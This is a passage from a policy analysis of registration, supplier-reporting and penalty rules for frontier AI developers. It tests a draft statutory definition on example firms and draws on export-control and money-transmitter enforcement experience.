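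The reports would include many companies that don't train models. A popular chatbot uses many chip-hours to answer its users, and the bill doesn't show whether the chips were used for that or for training. An operator may be able to tell from network traffic, because chips that train a model together keep exchanging data, but the pattern is less obvious for a small run. The office should therefore be able to ask a reported customer how it used the chips, with a penalty for a false answer.

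The FRONTIER Act would put the federal register in the same department as BIS. Officials could then compare registrations with licence applications and write to companies that had applied for a licence but not registered. Export law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so the bill should explicitly allow the register's staff to use them for this purpose.

### The first weeks of the rule

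Some Chinese laboratories, including those that Washington most wants to slow down, appear to depend heavily on computing power abroad. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months and expects to need a year or more for each if it loses all overseas computing, according to people who spoke anonymously to The Business Times. One of them said the rule could delay Z.AI's next large model until early 2027 or later.

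The operators have reacted quickly. Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI (*SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Also according to the summary, Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold. Data centres in Asia began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones.

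None of this shows that BIS can enforce the rule over several years. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote this one, and BIS now has to apply it to data centres worldwide. *The New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. The rule covers such arrangements because it includes "indirect" access, but the building's owner might know only about Speedmatrix, not Alibaba.

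SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to move their training home and use overseas machines to run the finished models. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, equivalent to about a million H100s at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. Moving training to China would help American export policy if it left the laboratories with less computing power. However, it would make a register less effective, because a data centre operator in Malaysia may answer an American official's questions about a training run, while one in Inner Mongolia will not.

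### Privacy and sovereignty

Checking customers' identities can intrude on many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. Under the January 2024 proposal, a student in Nairobi who rented a small server from an American company would have had to prove their identity. Requiring checks only above a large number of chip-hours avoids this, since few private individuals spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing.

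Companies' stronger complaint is that a competitor can infer that a new model is coming from how much computing a developer rents, and when. An office that collected this information from every large operator would be an attractive target for thieves. The reports should go to the office and stay off the public register. They need to list only the customer, its declared parent and the total hours, because officials can decide whom to ask without seeing the customer's data or code.

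Checking ownership can also conflict with other countries' laws. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns that the EU's data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership details that BIS wants. The law firm was writing about the suspended rule on companies half owned by listed ones, but the remote-access rule also requires operators to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The European problem seems manageable, because data protection law covers people, not companies, and allows processing for many legitimate purposes. The Chinese law is harder to satisfy because its purpose is to stop companies from carrying out foreign restrictions, so a data centre with business in both the United States and China may be unable to comply with both countries' laws.

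Governments can object too. Malaysia might ask why officials in Washington should decide which customers a Malaysian company may serve from a building in Johor. The United States answers that the chips are American and come with conditions. This argument is legally defensible, but it works only as long as nobody else makes good enough chips. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face penalties, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

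Registration requires much less than licensing, so other governments may cooperate without being threatened. Under an agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention, a Malaysian data centre operator could report its large customers to a Malaysian office, which could share the totals with other member countries, and they would do the same. This would be slower than a direct American order, and a government competing for data centres would have a reason not to join.

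## Testing a draft definition on example firms

A drafter who combined the rules from money transmission, chemicals, laboratories and export control might write something like the text below. It is an exercise, not a recommendation, and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

1. **Notice.** Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the state as a business must send the office a one-page notice within 30 days. The notice gives a name, a contact, the model the firm started from and the operations it added.
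2. **Registration.** Anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train one model, or all its models together in any 12 months, must register instead. So must anyone who plans to do so within six months. Failed runs and computing used to generate training data count.
3. **Lineage.** Anyone who spends more than $1 million on computing in any 12 months to train models on the outputs of a model that took more than 10^26 operations must register, even if the outputs came through another model.
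4. **Adding together.** The office adds up the operations and spending of a person, its affiliates and anyone who acts together with it to train models. A holder of 25 percent of a company's votes controls it unless the holder shows otherwise. People who act together choose one of them to register, and all are liable if nobody does.
5. **Splitting.** Nobody may divide training or spending among persons, models or periods for the purpose of avoiding these duties. Training a smaller model is not dividing.
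6. **Supplier reports.** Anyone who rents out computing power must report each customer that used more than 100,000 hours on an H100 chip, or the equivalent, in the past 12 months. Anyone who sells access to a model that took more than 10^26 operations must report suspected large-scale copying.
7. **Territory.** The law covers anyone who trains or offers models in the state, or whose parent has its headquarters there. A developer with no office in the state must name a resident representative.
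8. **Changing the numbers.** The office may raise or lower any number after it publishes its reasons and an outside body reviews them.

Registration here means filing a form. Unlike New York's, it brings no duty to publish a safety framework or pay for the office.

### The six firms again

| Firm | New York | Draft | Reason for the draft's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion in sales | Registers | Registers | A passes 10^26 operations by a wide margin. |
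| B: 2 × 10^26 operations, no sales | Reports only | Registers | The draft has no revenue test. A lab that can afford this much computing can afford to fill in a form. |
| C: distilled a model with 3 × 10^24 operations | Nothing | Registers | C spent about $4.2 million on computing, over four times the floor in clause 3. |
| D: added 10^25 operations to an open-weight model | Does not register | Sends a notice | D sells a modified model, but its own operations are a tenth of the threshold in clause 2. |
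| E: three firms, one model, one contract | Unclear | One firm registers for all three | Clause 4 adds their operations to get 1.2 × 10^26 and makes all three liable if nobody files. |
| F: foreign developer that sells in the state | Registers | Registers and names a representative | Sales in the state are enough under both. The representative gives officials somebody within reach. |

C's result depends on chip rental prices. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, so its cost would fall below the $1 million floor if chips rented for about 48 cents an hour instead of the $2 assumed here. Computing per dollar has improved by about 49 percent a year, and if rental prices fall at the same pace, C will drop below the floor in a little over three and a half years. A smaller copy trained with 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million today and would drop below the floor in about ten months.

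Somebody therefore needs the power to lower the floor quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulator can make rules, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature to update definitions. New York's rulemaking power probably does not cover numbers written into the statute. Legislators can take a long time to act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the US House floor.

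D does not have to register because clause 3 covers training on a model's outputs but not on its weights. If the clause covered both, D would have to register, because 10^25 operations cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. That would be defensible, since D spends more than three times as much as C. The draft requires only a notice because the notice names the model D started from, and officials can then ask for more. Even under the current wording, D would have to register if it had used a frontier model to write its training examples.

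The FRONTIER Act has wording that a lineage clause could borrow. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also apply to any model later trained "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal representations. A firm like C could therefore have a model under suspension without being on the federal register, and officials might not know whom to tell. The order may not bind C either, because it binds the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them.

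### Three firms that should stay out

The draft also covers people who should not have to register. Research group G, at a university, spends $30,000 a year on computing to train small models on a frontier model's answers. That is far below the floor in clause 3, but the university is a single legal person. If it has 40 such groups, they spend $1.2 million together, and the university would have to register.

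The federal reporting proposal (Federal Register, 2024) could have covered universities too, because its definition of "company" could include academic institutions, research centres and any other organised group. New York's exemption for academic research would keep them out, but it would also excuse a university that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A narrower fix is to apply clause 3 separately to each research project whose models the university does not sell, as the toxin rules do with each investigator. The 10^26-operation threshold in clause 2 would still apply to the university's total.

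H is a hobbyist who spends $20 adapting an open-weight model to a minority language and posts it online for free. If H accepts donations, an official could argue that H offers the model "as a business" and must give notice. Clause 1 should use the EU's test for a monetised release and say that donations do not count as monetisation.

Clause 4 could cover H as well, because volunteers who improve each other's published models might be "acting together". *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, warned that open-source contributors often work informally or across borders and are not equipped to track and report ownership and security. The clause should apply only to people who agreed in advance to train a particular model. That would cover the parties to E's contract but not someone who downloads a stranger's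 model and improves it. An exception for ordinary suppliers would also help, because a cloud company that rents chips to A might otherwise count as acting together with it.

The third firm, I, is a hotel chain that puts another company's chatbot on its website. Clause 1 covers it, along with thousands of shops, banks and dentists, because it is a business that offers a general-purpose model in the state. Adding "that it has trained or modified" would exclude them, if "modified" means changing the weights or adding an adapter and doesn't include writing instructions for the chatbot.

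If Firm I ran an open-weight chatbot on 12 rented H100s all year, it would use about 105,000 chip-hours, and clause 6 would still require the cloud operator to report it. Raising the reporting limit would make it easier for Firm C to hide. Instead, operators could leave out customers who certify that they do not train models. A false certificate would carry a penalty.

With these changes, clause 1 would read: "Anyone who trains a general-purpose AI model, or changes its weights or adds an adapter, and sells access to it in the state must send the office a one-page notice within 30 days." The results for A to F stay the same.

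### A checklist for the reviewer

A reviewer can ask four questions about each clause: who can see that someone has crossed the threshold, how hard it is to stay just under it, who bears the burden of proof, and what happens to those who never register. The table covers the first three for the draft.

| Clause | Who can see it? | Cost of staying just under | Who must prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
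| 1. Notice | Anyone who looks at what the firm sells | Giving up the sales | The office |
| 2. Registration | The developer, and in part the operators it rents from | Little, if 5 percent less training is enough | The office first, then the developer |
| 3. Lineage | The developer, and sometimes the seller of the original model | For C, about three quarters of its training | The office first, then the developer |
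| 4. Adding together | The parties, and sometimes a company registry | Reducing a stake to 24 percent | The shareholder, if it holds 25 percent |
| 5. Splitting | Usually only insiders | No fixed line to stay under | The office, including the purpose |
| 6. Supplier reports | The operator, from its bills | For C, renting from at least 21 operators | The operator |

Clause 2 does worst on cost because a developer can avoid registering by training slightly less. Its yearly total and the short form both make this less tempting. Clause 5 does worst on proof because the company usually holds the evidence.

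"The office first, then the developer" means that the office must have grounds for a question before the developer has to answer it. Suppose operators report that C used 2.1 million chip-hours. That is enough to justify a question, but it doesn't prove that C trained a model on somebody else's outputs. C has the training records, so the law could require it to produce them or register. Because a penalty is more serious, the office should have to prove the whole case before imposing one. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government when a developer challenges a provisional emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce would have to show adequate evidence for the order and give the developer the information behind it.

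### Finding developers that never register

The last question is the hardest, and the best evidence on it comes from money transmission. Under 2005 guidance, banks should report customers who appear to run a money business without the required registration or licence. FinCEN's *SAR Activity Review* counted 5,278 such reports in 2011, when about 41,000 businesses were registered. More than a quarter of the reports described people working in grocery or convenience stores.

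A bank can see a shop's deposits and loses its own good standing if it ignores them, so it often notices shops that are missing from the register. But of the about 10,300 banks and similar institutions that filed any suspicious activity reports that year, 200 wrote over 90 percent of the reports about unregistered money businesses.

After a failed car bombing in Times Square in May 2010, FinCEN staff also searched banks' reports for words that might point to unregistered transmitters. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *FinCEN Continues to Face Challenges with Money Services Businesses* (2015) found that FinCEN later took its staff off that project but started a similar search in 2013.

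Few cases ended in a penalty. FinCEN's page about failure to register lists 18, from December 2010 to July 2017. Six date from 2011, the year of the 5,278 reports, and none from 2012 or 2013. Comparing penalties with reports makes enforcement look weaker than it was, because several reports can concern one shop, some suspicions were surely wrong, and some businesses may have registered after a warning. The comparison still suggests that collecting reports achieves little without staff to follow them up.

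The register was little help in checking who was missing. FinCEN had no duty to verify entries and told the inspector general it lacked the resources to do so. One stand-alone market had reported 823,563 branches. In January 2015 the downloadable list still contained 16,555 expired registrations. An AI register would be far shorter, but the draft gives developers no way to leave it, so it would fill up with those that had stopped training. A drafter could copy a rule from the 2024 federal proposal, under which a company with nothing new to report could stop filing after seven quarterly statements saying so.

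Current state AI laws have no source like the banks. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, New York and California put duties only on developers, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 also covered companies that provide computing power. The supplier reports in clause 6 would fill this gap. Employees are another source, and IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary channel for company staff and third parties. New York's Act lets the public report safety incidents but has no channel for reporting an unregistered developer. It also lacks the whistleblower protections that CSIS found in most comparable frameworks, so an engineer who reported one to the office might have to rely on other laws for protection.

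On November 17, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and hiring was under way, EconoTimes reported. The unit should easily find the best-known laboratories. A firm like C would be much harder to find, though New York's law doesn't yet require it to register.

### What registration costs, and what hiding should cost

The main official estimate is for the 2024 federal proposal, which the Bureau of Industry and Security expected to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across zero to 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided this by 15 to get about 333 hours per company. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers in a different estimate, that is about $33,500 a year. If the proposal covered only five companies, each would need 1,000 hours a year, at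 a cost of about $100,000.

Industry groups told the government that 5,000 hours was much too low. Rinehart also cites the head of a crypto payments company, who put the annual cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 per company, at least 17 times the $33,500 figure. She did not run an AI laboratory, and the trade groups wanted a lighter rule, so their estimates may be high. The official estimate may be no more accurate. Rinehart describes a 2018 GAO review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, in which one was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

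All these figures are for a heavier duty than the draft would impose. Under that duty, companies would have filed every quarter and then answered detailed questions about security, safety tests and who held their models' weights. A form with names, owners and a compute total should take a fraction of that time. In New York, the cost of the form probably matters less than the developer's share of the office's expenses, which the Act does not cap.

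On a simple calculation, a penalty deters hiding if it exceeds the cost of complying divided by the chance of discovery. If registering costs $33,500 and officials find one hidden developer in ten, the penalty must exceed $335,000. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 over a year, which is just enough. If officials find only one in a hundred, the penalty must exceed $3.35 million. If the highest industry estimate of the cost of complying is right, New York's penalty would be too small even if officials found every hidden developer within a year.

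The attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation, which makes hiding much riskier for a company with $500 million in sales. New York's penalty for not paying a share of the office's costs is weaker, because it equals the amount owed. A developer that is caught hiding pays only what it would have owed anyway, plus the daily penalty for not filing.

Duties that are cheap to meet need much smaller penalties. If the draft's one-page notice takes a lawyer two hours, it costs about $200, and a penalty of a little over $20,000 would be enough even if officials caught only one in a hundred firms that failed to file. But registration with FinCEN is free and the fine for not registering is $5,000 a day, and thousands of suspected failures to register still turned up in a single year. Some shopkeepers may not have known about the rule, in which case a larger fine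 would not have deterred them.

The checklist shows that the draft has no penalty. A ninth clause could read: "Anyone who fails to file owes a daily penalty from the day the duty began. The office may waive it for a person who files before the office makes contact." The penalty runs from the first day because a firm could otherwise hide for free until it received a warning letter. The waiver gives a firm that discovers its mistake a reason to come forward.
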